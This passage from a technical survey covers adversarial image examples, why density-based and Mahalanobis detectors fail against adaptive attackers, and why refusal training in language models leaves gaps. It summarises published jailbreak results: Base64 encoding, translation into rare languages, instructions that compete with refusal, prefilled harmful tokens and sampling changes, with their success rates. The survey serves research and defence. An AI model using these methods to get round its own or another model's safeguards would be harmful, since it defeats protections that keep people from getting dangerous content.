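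The evidence is clearer that the part of an adversarial change that lies along the data manifold looks different from the part that lies off it. When an attack turned an 8 into a 2, the part along the manifold was a step toward opening the loops of the 8, while the rest was hard to interpret. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) reports the same contrast in networks' gradients, and finds that adversarial training brings the gradients closer to the manifold.

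### Everything a network would call a cat

The experiments above start from real images and examine the images near them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead consider every possible image that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class, and usually include an image if the network gives the class a probability above 0.9. To sample from the set, they start with random pixels and adjust them until the probability passes that level.

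They estimate the dimension of the set in two ways. The first, the participation ratio, measures how many directions the samples spread out in. If the variances along the main directions are λ₁, λ₂, ..., the ratio is (Σλ)²/Σλ². Two equal variances give 2, while variances of 1 and 0.01 give about 1.02. The second method compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension rises. It underestimates the dimension unless there are enormously many samples.

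For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for a standard network and about 20 for photographs. Images sampled from the networks' sets look like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set this large comes close to every image, so any photograph of a dog has an image near it that the network labels "cat".

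The participation ratio measures how widely the set spreads, rather than its dimension in the strict sense. Strictly, the set always has the full 3,072 dimensions, because if an image gets a probability of 0.95, sufficiently small changes in any direction will keep the probability above 0.9. The tube around the data in the previous section is similar. The comparison with people is also indirect, because Salvatore and colleagues measured collections of photographs, not the full range of images people would recognise as a cat, which also includes drawings and noisy pictures.

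They tested their explanation on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under strong attacks. More robust networks had perceptual manifolds that were lower in dimension and farther from random images. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. In a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, the samples were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

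This correlation is striking because nobody had trained the networks to reduce the dimension. However, robust networks are also less confident, typically giving 60–70% probability to photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks often give at least 95%. A 90% threshold is therefore much harder for a robust network to reach, which could explain part of the difference in dimension.

The mathematical argument uses a simplified model in which the set is an ellipsoid. As the dimension rises to its maximum, the squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50. But the attacks in the robustness test can change each colour value by at most 8/255, which allows a squared distance of only about 3. The model explains the direction of the trend but not why such small changes are enough.

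### Which accounts conflict

Several of these accounts describe different errors. The errors on the spheres are the same kind as Stutz and colleagues' on-manifold examples, and more data reduces both. The features that Ilyas and colleagues found can exist in the same network as the peculiarities that Nakkiran found.

Results conflict on whether lower test error makes a network robust. On the spheres, lowering test error is the only way to move errors substantially farther away. Stutz and colleagues found that it made almost no difference against the usual attacks on images, and the MNIST results of Gilmer and colleagues also suggest that the spheres are a poor guide to images.

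Shamir and colleagues describe their model as complementary to the non-robust features account, but the two differ on what adversarial training does. Ilyas and colleagues say it stops a network from relying on features that an attacker can easily reverse, while Shamir and colleagues say the network learns much the same boundary with deeper dimples. Salvatore and colleagues favour a third description, in which robust networks shrink the whole set of images they accept instead of ignoring particular features.

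Explanations conflict over what causes the network's response off the manifold, and this is the conflict that matters most for the link to training. The response may be left over from the random starting weights, or it may come from a pattern the network correctly learned from the data. Either can produce adversarial images off the manifold, so finding an attack there doesn't establish that missing data caused it.

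The usual attacks on images produce images that lie off the data manifold, but an attacker can also stay on the manifold by making larger changes. Since a jailbreak doesn't have to be a small change, having to stay on the manifold may barely limit someone writing one.

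## What density scores measure, and how image detectors based on them failed

The usual adversarial images lie off the data manifold, so a detector of unusual images should catch them. The simplest such detector fits a probability model to ordinary images and rejects any image with a low density. But density can be a poor measure of how unusual an image is, even when the model is perfect.

### A point can have the highest density and never occur

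In a standard normal distribution with 10,000 dimensions, each coordinate is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. A sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 10,000 squared draws that average 1 each, so the distance is about 100. Its standard deviation is only about 0.7, so practically every sample lies between 97 and 103 from the origin.

The log density at distance *r* from the origin is a constant minus *r*²/2, so it is 5,000 nats higher at the origin than at distance 100 (each nat is a factor of about 2.7 in density). The density is highest at the origin, yet samples almost never land near it.

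This happens because probability is density times volume, and almost all the volume is far from the origin. Moving from distance 100 to 50 raises the log density by 3,750 nats. But a shell at distance 50 has about 2^10,000 times less volume than one at 100, which lowers the log probability by about 6,930 nats.

A detector that rejects inputs with low density would accept the origin, where the density is highest. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a normal distribution centred on a plain grey image, whose samples never look like plain grey. The paper proposes checking whether an input belongs to the typical set, the inputs whose log density is close to the average for samples. In our example, the log density of samples has a standard deviation of about 71 nats. The origin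 fails the check because its log density is about 70 standard deviations above the average.

The typicality check can also miss outliers. A point with 100 in its first coordinate and zeros everywhere else lies at exactly the typical distance, so it passes, even though its first coordinate is 100 standard deviations from the mean. Nalisnick and colleagues designed their test mainly for batches of inputs and found that its success on the same pair of datasets varied drastically with the type of model.

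### Which points look rare depends on the coordinates

Suppose a variable *X* is uniform between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no value looks rarer than another. If we record *X*² instead, we lose no information, since we can take the square root. But squaring squeezes some values together and spreads others apart, and the density at the new position of *x* is 1/(2*x*). The value 0.1 moves to 0.01, where the density is 5, and the value 0.9 moves to 0.81, where the density is about 0.56. The original value 0.9 now looks nine times as rare as 0.1. If we record 1 − (1 − *X*)² instead, the two densities swap.

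The probability of an event doesn't change. *X* falls between 0.09 and 0.11 with probability 0.02 however we record it. In general, an invertible change of coordinates *f* divides the density at each point by the factor by which *f* stretches volume there:

density of *f*(*X*) at *f*(*x*) = density of *X* at *x* ÷ |det *J*(*x*)|

Here *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *f*, and its determinant gives the stretching factor.

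Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. Under mild conditions, for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible change of coordinates that makes every point's density equal to its score. We can therefore choose coordinates so that density ranks the points in almost any order. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution the same.

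Le Lan and Dinh argue that even when nobody chooses coordinates to confuse a detector, pixel values depend on camera sensor tuning, image processing and downsampling. People rarely make these choices with anomaly detection in mind. In one example, nearly all of a picture's pixels are shades of black and a few are white. The white pixels stand out to a person, but they occupy only a thousandth of the volume in colour space, so they have the same density as the black ones. A density score flags only one particular dark grey.

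Dividing one density by another removes the dependence on coordinates, because the stretching factor cancels. The second density has to describe how anomalies are distributed, which the designer must guess in advance. Using density alone amounts to guessing that anomalies are uniformly distributed. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that density is the optimal score if that guess is right. The guess is implausible for an attacker, who chooses inputs for their effect on the model.

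Strings of text have probabilities rather than densities, so this argument doesn't apply directly to perplexity filters. But Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of tokens, encoding or language is similarly arbitrary and also changes the probabilities.

### The likelihood paradox

Density scores can do very badly on real images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, an image model that computes an image's exact density, and tested it on images from other datasets. The table gives the average negative log density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means that the model assigns the images a higher density.

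| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | New CIFAR-10 images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images of a single colour | 0.589 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | New FashionMNIST images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension means that the model gives a typical house-number image a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical new image from its own dataset. Two other types of model gave the same result, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers doesn't give CIFAR-10 images higher densities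 than house numbers.

Like the origin in the 10,000-dimensional example, house numbers have a high density under the CIFAR-10 model, but the model practically never generates anything like them.

### Explanations for the paradox

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less. Their approximate analysis covers a restricted version of Glow, but a normal distribution shows the same effect. Data with the same mean as our 10,000-dimensional distribution but a variance of 0.8 have an average squared distance from the origin of 8,000, and their log density is on average 1,000 nats higher than that of the distribution's own samples. If the explanation is right, reducing an image's contrast should make it more probable. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by moving pixel values closer to mid-grey, and the images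 became more probable.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the paradox to image simplicity. They measured how far standard image compressors could shrink each image, and for models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was below −0.9. They also averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, which makes it simpler without making it depict anything. The noise's likelihood rose at every step.

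Their correction subtracts an image's compressed size from its negative log likelihood, both in bits per dimension. This is in effect a density ratio, with the compressor as the second model. To compare scores, they use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. For house numbers, the correction raised Glow's AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950. For CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar photographs with different classes, it raised Glow's AUROC only from 0.582 to 0.736, and that of a version of PixelCNN only from 0.526 to 0.535. The correction thus mostly helps when the unfamiliar images are much simpler than the familiar ones, and an attacker has no reason to send simple images.

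Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) gave a related explanation in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. They found that models like Glow mainly learn how neighbouring pixels relate to one another, which has little to do with what an image shows. They improved detection by changing the models' architecture.

Researchers disagree about whether a more accurate model would solve the problem. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues that the models are at fault, and gives an example where the best-fitting bell curve peaks at zero although values near zero are highly atypical of the data. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) argues that the paradox isn't clear evidence of a badly fitted model, because typical samples need not have the highest density. Le Lan and Dinh's result is stronger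 because it covers models with no error. Both sides can be right about real image models, which surely have errors, but fixing those errors would not guarantee a good detector.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can give unfamiliar images a high density and still almost never generate them. Its example has two clusters in three dimensions. The familiar cluster is a sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The unfamiliar cluster is a thread, with σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and contains only a fraction δ of the probability. The density at the centre of the thread is about δσ/ε times the density at the centre of the sheet. With σ = 1, δ = one in a million and ε = one in ten million, the thread is ten times as dense as the sheet, but only one sample in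 a million comes from it.

The local intrinsic dimension at a point is the number of directions in which the data extend around it (two for the sheet, one for the thread). Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an image only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are high. This also explains why the paradox runs in only one direction, since a model can confine simple data, but not complicated data, to a tiny volume.

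The paradox also appears in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched such models for their most probable images and found cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, though the training data contained neither. Researchers were still working on corrections in August 2026, when *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observed that most corrections still reduce an image to one or a few numbers.

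### Detectors built for adversarial images

The paradox concerns ordinary images from other datasets. Adversarial images might be easier to detect, because the noise an attack adds makes an image more complicated and so probably lowers its density. In 2017 and 2018, researchers proposed several detectors based on this general idea.

Yang Song and colleagues' PixelDefend uses a PixelCNN model to compare an image's density with the densities of training images. It then makes small changes to the image to raise its density before passing it to the classifier.

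Other detectors measure density in the classifier's activations. Feinman and colleagues' kernel density detector centres a small bell curve on the activations of each training image in the predicted class. A new image's score is the average height of these curves at its activations, so an image whose activations are far from those of all these training images scores near zero.

Xingjun Ma and colleagues instead estimate local intrinsic dimension from the distances *r*₁ to *r*ₖ between an image's activations and those of its *k* nearest neighbours:

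estimate = −1 ÷ average of ln(*r*ᵢ/*r*ₖ)

The estimate rises as the distances to the neighbours become more alike, as it does in the neighbour method that Salvatore and colleagues used. It is about 1.4 if the neighbours are typically at half the farthest distance, and about 9.5 if they are typically at 90% of that distance. Ma's detector treats a high value as a sign of an attack, while Kamkari and colleagues treat a low value as a sign of unfamiliar data. These rules are compatible because the first applies to a classifier's activations and the second to a generative model's density over images.

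The most influential of these detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from an average in units of the data's own spread. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, define the score of an image *x* as

*M*(*x*) = max over classes *c* of −(*f*(*x*) − μ_*c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μ_*c*)

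where *f*(*x*) is the vector of activations, μ_*c* is the average activation vector of the training images in class *c*, and Σ is a covariance matrix that all the classes share. A very negative score means that the image is far from every class. If the activations of each class really followed a normal distribution with covariance Σ, the score would be twice the log density under the closest class, plus a constant.

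Σ⁻¹ weights the squared deviation in each direction by the inverse of the variance, so the squared distance is the sum of *y*ᵢ²/λᵢ, where *y*ᵢ is the deviation from the class average along direction *i* and λᵢ is the variance of the training data in that direction. If two directions have variances of 100 and 0.01, a deviation of 1 adds 0.01 to the sum in the first direction and 100 in the second.

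Lee and colleagues' full detector combines scores from several layers. At a 5% false alarm rate on CIFAR-10, it caught 95.8% of the images from a strong attack, compared with 82.9% for Ma's detector. But the attacks were fixed and were not designed to evade the detector.

### What the Mahalanobis score picks up

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) found in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* that the score's success comes mostly from directions the classifier hardly uses. They sorted the 512 directions of a CIFAR-10 network's final activations by variance and tested the top nine separately from the rest.

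| Directions used | Accuracy at classifying CIFAR-10 | AUROC for detecting house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 0.939 |
| The 9 with the most variance | 94.1% | 0.881 |
| The other 503 | 20.5% | 0.941 |

Nine directions are enough to classify the images, and the other 503 are enough to detect the unfamiliar ones, so an unusual score is only weakly related to whether the classifier will make a mistake. An attacker might also evade such a detector easily, because changes along the low-variance directions barely affect the predicted class.

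Distance in activation space can also miss inputs that are plainly unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis score to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, close to guessing. The network hadn't been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its activations for the two largely overlapped. Keeping only the most informative directions could improve detection considerably, but the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose the right ones without knowing what the anomalies will look like.

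### When the attacker knows about the detector

These detectors did badly against attackers who knew about them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors, including the kernel density one, and concluded that the properties thought to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not. Many of the detectors failed even against attackers who didn't know about them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got past both PixelDefend and Ma's detector.

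The title of the second paper refers to a general problem with testing defences. Attacks on images usually follow the gradient, and a defence can make the gradient useless without making the classifier more robust. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists three ways this happens: the defence makes the gradient missing or incorrect, adds randomness to it, or runs the input through so many steps that the gradient vanishes or explodes. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that the adversarial images still exist and are only harder to find. One warning sign is that attacks without access to the model's internals succeed where attacks with full access fail.

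The Mahalanobis detector has done no better. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) tested it on the reverse of the usual adversarial images. He changed CIFAR-10 images so heavily that people could no longer recognise them, while the network still gave the original, correct label with almost complete confidence. In a small pilot study, five volunteers identified only 9% of images changed about as much as those used to test the detector.

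These images should be easy to flag as unusual, and the Mahalanobis detector initially caught all of them at a false alarm rate of 5%. When Borji adapted the attack to evade the detector, the detection rate fell to 0%, even though the images were just as heavily altered and the network still gave at least 99% of them the original label. A second detector, fitted to different data, also caught none, so the attacker didn't need to know the exact detector in use.

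Borji's result shows that looking ordinary to a detector is different from looking ordinary to a person. It doesn't directly measure how well the detector handles typical adversarial images, because his images don't cause a wrong answer. The detector's performance also depended on the type of network. With a vision transformer, it caught only 43–50% of adversarial images, even when the attack wasn't designed to evade it.

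Such detectors are easy to fool partly because a score is a single number. The images with any particular score generally form a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space, so requiring an ordinary score rules out very little. The point with 100 in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere passes the typicality check for the same reason. A detector could combine several scores, but Borji found that an attack could defeat detectors at two layers at once.

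### Why robust detection is almost as hard as robust classification

Better detectors might still be possible. But Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt that detecting altered images is much easier than classifying them correctly. He considers a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust for an image up to a distance ε if it classifies the original correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects every altered image within ε. He proves that anyone with such a classifier can build one that has no option to reject and is equally robust up to ε/2.

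The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it accepts the image, give the class that it outputs.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of the altered one for an image that the detector accepts, and give that image's class.

If the attacker has moved the original by at most ε/2, the search must succeed, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different image first, that image is at most ε/2 from the altered one, so it is at most ε from the original. The detector is robust up to ε, so any image it accepts within that distance gets the correct class.

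Error-correcting codes rely on the same idea. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, because it takes three errors to turn one valid message into the other. But it can correct only one, by choosing the closest valid message.

The theorem's construction requires searching every image within ε/2, which is not feasible for a neural network, so it doesn't give a usable classifier. In principle, practical robust detection could therefore be much easier than practical robust classification. Tramèr doubts this because the construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can reach perfect robust accuracy on the training images but do much worse on new ones.

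He therefore used the theorem as a plausibility check. He took the published results of 14 detectors and worked out how robust a classifier each implied. For 12 of them, the implied classifier was far more robust than any that researchers had built. The table shows his figures for three of the detectors described above, alongside the best classifiers he knew of at the time.

| Detector | Dataset | Size of change detected (ε) | Implied robust accuracy at ε/2 | Best known robust accuracy at ε/2 |
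|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 in total | At least 43% | 36% |
| Local intrinsic dimension | MNIST | 4.2 in total | At least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per colour value | At least 81% | 59% |

Tramèr thinks the detectors were probably weaker than they appeared, mainly because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks. The alternative is that simple statistical tests had produced an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification. One paper even claimed that its detector resisted changes larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class. With changes that large, an attacker could replace one digit with another.

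The best evidence that the theorem matters in practice comes from defences with mathematical guarantees, because their robustness figures don't depend on how strong the test attacks were. On CIFAR-10, a guaranteed detector was robust on 37% of images to perturbations of up to 8/255, and a guaranteed classifier was robust on 39% at half that distance. This is almost exactly the relationship the theorem predicts.

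The theorem holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the number of edited tokens between two prompts. But it is less informative about jailbreaks, because it covers only attacks within a fixed distance of an original input, and jailbreaks don't have that limit. Detecting jailbreaks could therefore be easier or harder than detecting adversarial images. Finding out which requires tests on prompts, with attackers who know about the detector.

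## How refusal is learned and where its training data run out

Developers use examples to teach a language model to refuse. Whether it refuses a jailbreak prompt therefore depends on which prompts those examples contain and how well the training generalizes to other prompts.

### Two ways to teach refusal

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on harmful prompts paired with written refusals. For a prompt *x* and a refusal made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces

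loss = −Σ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, ..., *y*ₜ₋₁)

so each token of the refusal becomes more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it.

Preference training uses comparisons instead. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to maximise

average over training prompts and the model's answers of *r*(*x*, answer) − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

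where *r* is the reward and the KL divergence measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. The number β sets the strength of this penalty. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), pursues the same goal without a separate reward model.

The penalty keeps the model from drifting into useless behavior, such as refusing everything, but Su and colleagues think it also helps jailbreaks survive. For any one prompt, the best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e*^(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives harmful answers 70% of the time and otherwise refuses. If refusals earn 5β more reward, harmful answers fall to about 1.5%, and if they earn 10β more, to about 0.01%, but no finite reward brings them to zero.

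Both methods average only over the prompts in a training set. People have to write or rate the examples, which limits how many there can be. Combining 100 harmful topics with 100 languages and 20 formats gives 200,000 combinations, before any variation in wording. Pretraining covers many of those languages and formats because they appear online.

A combination missing from the training data doesn't have to be a weakness, because training on one prompt changes weights that the model also uses for others. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that DPO on English examples alone also made multilingual models less toxic in other languages. It attributes this to internal units that contribute to toxic text in several languages. The effect carried over better between languages when the model could match their sentences more accurately. The tests covered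 only languages with large or moderate amounts of text online.

### Requests that a model can read but has not learned to refuse

Wei and colleagues' clearest example of mismatched generalisation is Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. In 2023, they tested it on 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests.

| Model | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers with Base64 | Unclear answers with Base64 |
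|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3% | 34% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 0% | 38% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 3% | 91% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read the encoding, so the weakness appeared only in the more capable models. Wei and colleagues expected later models to have more such weaknesses as they learned to read more encodings. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023) also found that models differed in which ciphers they could use.

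One Base64 result fits this explanation less well. The high success rates came when both the request and the answer were in Base64. When only the request was encoded, the success rate was 9% for GPT-4 (three requests, compared with one in plain English) and 0% for Claude. If the models simply had no refusal training on encoded requests, encoding the request should have been enough. Wei and colleagues infer that what a model has already written in its answer affects whether it refuses.

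The Base64 weakness didn't last. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) found that Base64 worked on only one of 520 requests to a June 2023 version of GPT-4. They suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against it.

### Rare languages in 2023

Yong and colleagues translated the same 520 requests into 12 languages with Google Translate. The table gives their results for English and the four languages with the least data.

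| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |

For 79% of the requests, asking in at least one of these four languages produced a harmful answer. That figure is based on four attempts per request, while the English figure is based on one. But four attempts in languages with plenty of data, such as Italian and Hindi, succeeded for only 11% of requests.

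GPT-4 almost never refused requests in Hmong, but it gave harmful answers less often than it did in Zulu. It often identified the language or translated the request instead of answering it. The success rate therefore depends on both how often the model refuses and how well it can answer, and the coverage explanation applies only to refusal.

### The language gap in current models

The safety gap between the languages researchers usually test has largely closed in the strongest models. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran a 2023 test called MultiJail on 13 models, most of them from 2025 and 2026. The models gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in low-resource languages (those with little text online) and 22.2% of the time in high-resource ones. The difference was at most half a percentage point in either direction for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it was 2.8 points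 for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for the small open model Llama 3.1-8B.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect safety scores both in English and across four languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, twelve other models averaged 0.03 lower across the four languages than in English alone. The gap between English and the other three languages is slightly larger, because a quarter of the multilingual prompts are the English ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, fell from 0.65 to 0.53, so it scored about 0.49 on the other three languages.

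Some models are less safe in English than in other languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations, each a model with particular sampling settings. English was the least safe language for 22 of them, including all 16 Grok configurations. Across those 16, 22% of responses in English were harmful, compared with 12% in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompt explained very little of this difference. The count of 22 overstates how many models are least safe in English, since many configurations share a model. GPT models were still often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

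These results don't extend to all low-resource languages. MultiJail's low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and Yong and colleagues classed Bengali as mid-resource. *LSR* (2026) tested four West African languages and found refusal rates of 35–55%, compared with about 90% in English.

Better results in a language could mean that developers added safety examples in it, or that refusal now carries over better from other languages without them. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) points out that separating the effects of pretraining and safety training would require data on how much both cover each language. The coverage explanation predicts that added examples would help, but a narrower gap between languages doesn't show that added examples caused it.

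### Harm that a model detects but doesn't refuse

A model might answer a harmful request in Khmer because it doesn't internally represent the request as harmful, or because it does but still fails to refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) distinguishes between these explanations in three open models with 7–9 billion parameters. The models refused 88% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages but only 44% in six low-resource ones.

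Aziz and colleagues took the average activations for harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is a direction in activation space, and a prompt's harmfulness score is how far its activations extend along it. In most of the 23 languages tested, a random harmful prompt had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one. The models therefore carried information about harm even in languages where they often failed to refuse.

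However, harmful prompts scored lower in the low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt scores above 5. If harmful prompts in English score about 8 and harmless ones about 2, the model handles both correctly. If the scores in Khmer are about 4 and 0, the two groups are still easy to tell apart, but the model refuses neither.

The direction also affects behavior. Removing it from the activations eliminated nearly all refusals in one model and most in the other two. Adding more of it restored many refusals in low-resource languages, though some prompts still got an answer. This suggests that much of what a model learns in safety training carries over to rare languages, but too weakly to trigger a refusal.

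### When instructions compete with refusal

The competing-objectives explanation doesn't require any gap in the data. Suppose the log-odds of refusing a plain harmful request are 4, a probability of about 98%. Adding an instruction that the model has learned to follow lowers the log-odds by 6, to −2, so the probability of refusal falls to about 12%. Training may have determined both effects precisely, and the outcome depends on which is larger.

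This predicts that success should depend on what a prompt tells the model to do, even when prompts are about equally unusual. Wei and colleagues tested two such pairs on GPT-4 in 2023. Prompts that told the model to open agreeably succeeded on 22% of requests, compared with 6% for prompts that told it to open with a neutral greeting. Prompts that discouraged the usual wording of refusals succeeded on 25%, while those with the reverse instructions succeeded on none. Coverage alone does not explain these differences. The test used only 32 requests, however, so the first difference is between seven successes and two.

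If the aims conflict, strengthening refusal should also make the model refuse some harmless prompts. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request that involved role-play, probably because Anthropic had trained it on such requests, but it also refused a harmless request in the same form. For each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the 28 kinds of attack still worked.

Wei and colleagues argue that more data or a larger model won't remove the conflict, because it is part of the training objective. But when Yong and colleagues tested the June version of GPT-4, the agreeable openings succeeded on only 2.5% of requests and the restrictions on refusal wording on 12%. The two studies used different requests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that further training can resolve particular conflicts. Whether an instruction outweighs refusal may depend on whether safety training included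 the two together.

### Refusal that lasts only a few tokens

A second rival explanation concerns the answer, not the prompt. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a prompt *x* is a product:

P(*h* | *x*) = P(first token | *x*) × P(the rest | *x*, first token)

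Training can bring the product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. The model then almost never begins a harmful answer, but if it does begin one, it is as likely to finish it as it was before training.

Qi and colleagues found that this shortcut is easily available. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of 330 harmful requests. When they made its answers begin with a standard apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2%. They also compared the token-by-token predictions of safety-trained models and their pretrained versions on harmful answers. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later.

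Refusal training gives a model almost no practice in recovering from a harmful opening. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer. In preference training, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening.

Unlike the others, this account predicts that a model can fail on exactly the kind of prompt it learned to refuse. The safety-trained model Llama-2-7B-Chat normally answered almost none of the harmful requests. When its answer already contained five harmful tokens, it continued harmfully 42% of the time, and with 40 such tokens, 57%. Changing only the random sampling settings produced harmful answers to 55% of the requests. Neither change altered the request itself, so a detector of unusual prompts would have found nothing unusual.

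Qi and colleagues then trained the model further on 256 examples in which the answer starts out harmful and turns into a refusal, along with ordinary harmless examples.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five harmful tokens already present | 42% | 3% |
| Forty harmful tokens already present | 57% | 5% |
| Varied sampling settings | 55% | 11% |
| Optimised suffix | 37% | 18% |

The shallow-training account thus also attributes jailbreaks partly to gaps in the training data. The missing examples are partial answers, though, which a map of prompts doesn't include. The weaker result for optimised suffixes suggests that shallow training isn't the only reason those suffixes work.

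Later work suggests the weakness is still common but avoidable. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of harm grow stronger as a harmful answer continues, but can be read clearly only at certain tokens, such as those that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three models in stages. This suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO.

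*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave models an English request and a web page in another language. Translating the page had no consistent effect on harmful answers. But when four closed models had to answer in the page's language, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% to 57.4%. The rise was concentrated in Chinese and Hindi, not in the rarer Igbo and Swahili, so a shortage of text in the language is probably not the cause. One possibility is that the habit of opening with a refusal is strongest in English.

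### A statistical argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable

Su and colleagues' framework in *Mission Impossible* divides a prompt into a concept, which is its subject matter, and a query, which is the way it asks. An attacker may change the query but not the concept. The main result rests on three assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which answers are possible, and the query changes only their probabilities.
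- Safety training leaves harmful answers possible.
- An attacker can find queries that move the model's distribution of answers up to a distance ε towards harmful ones.

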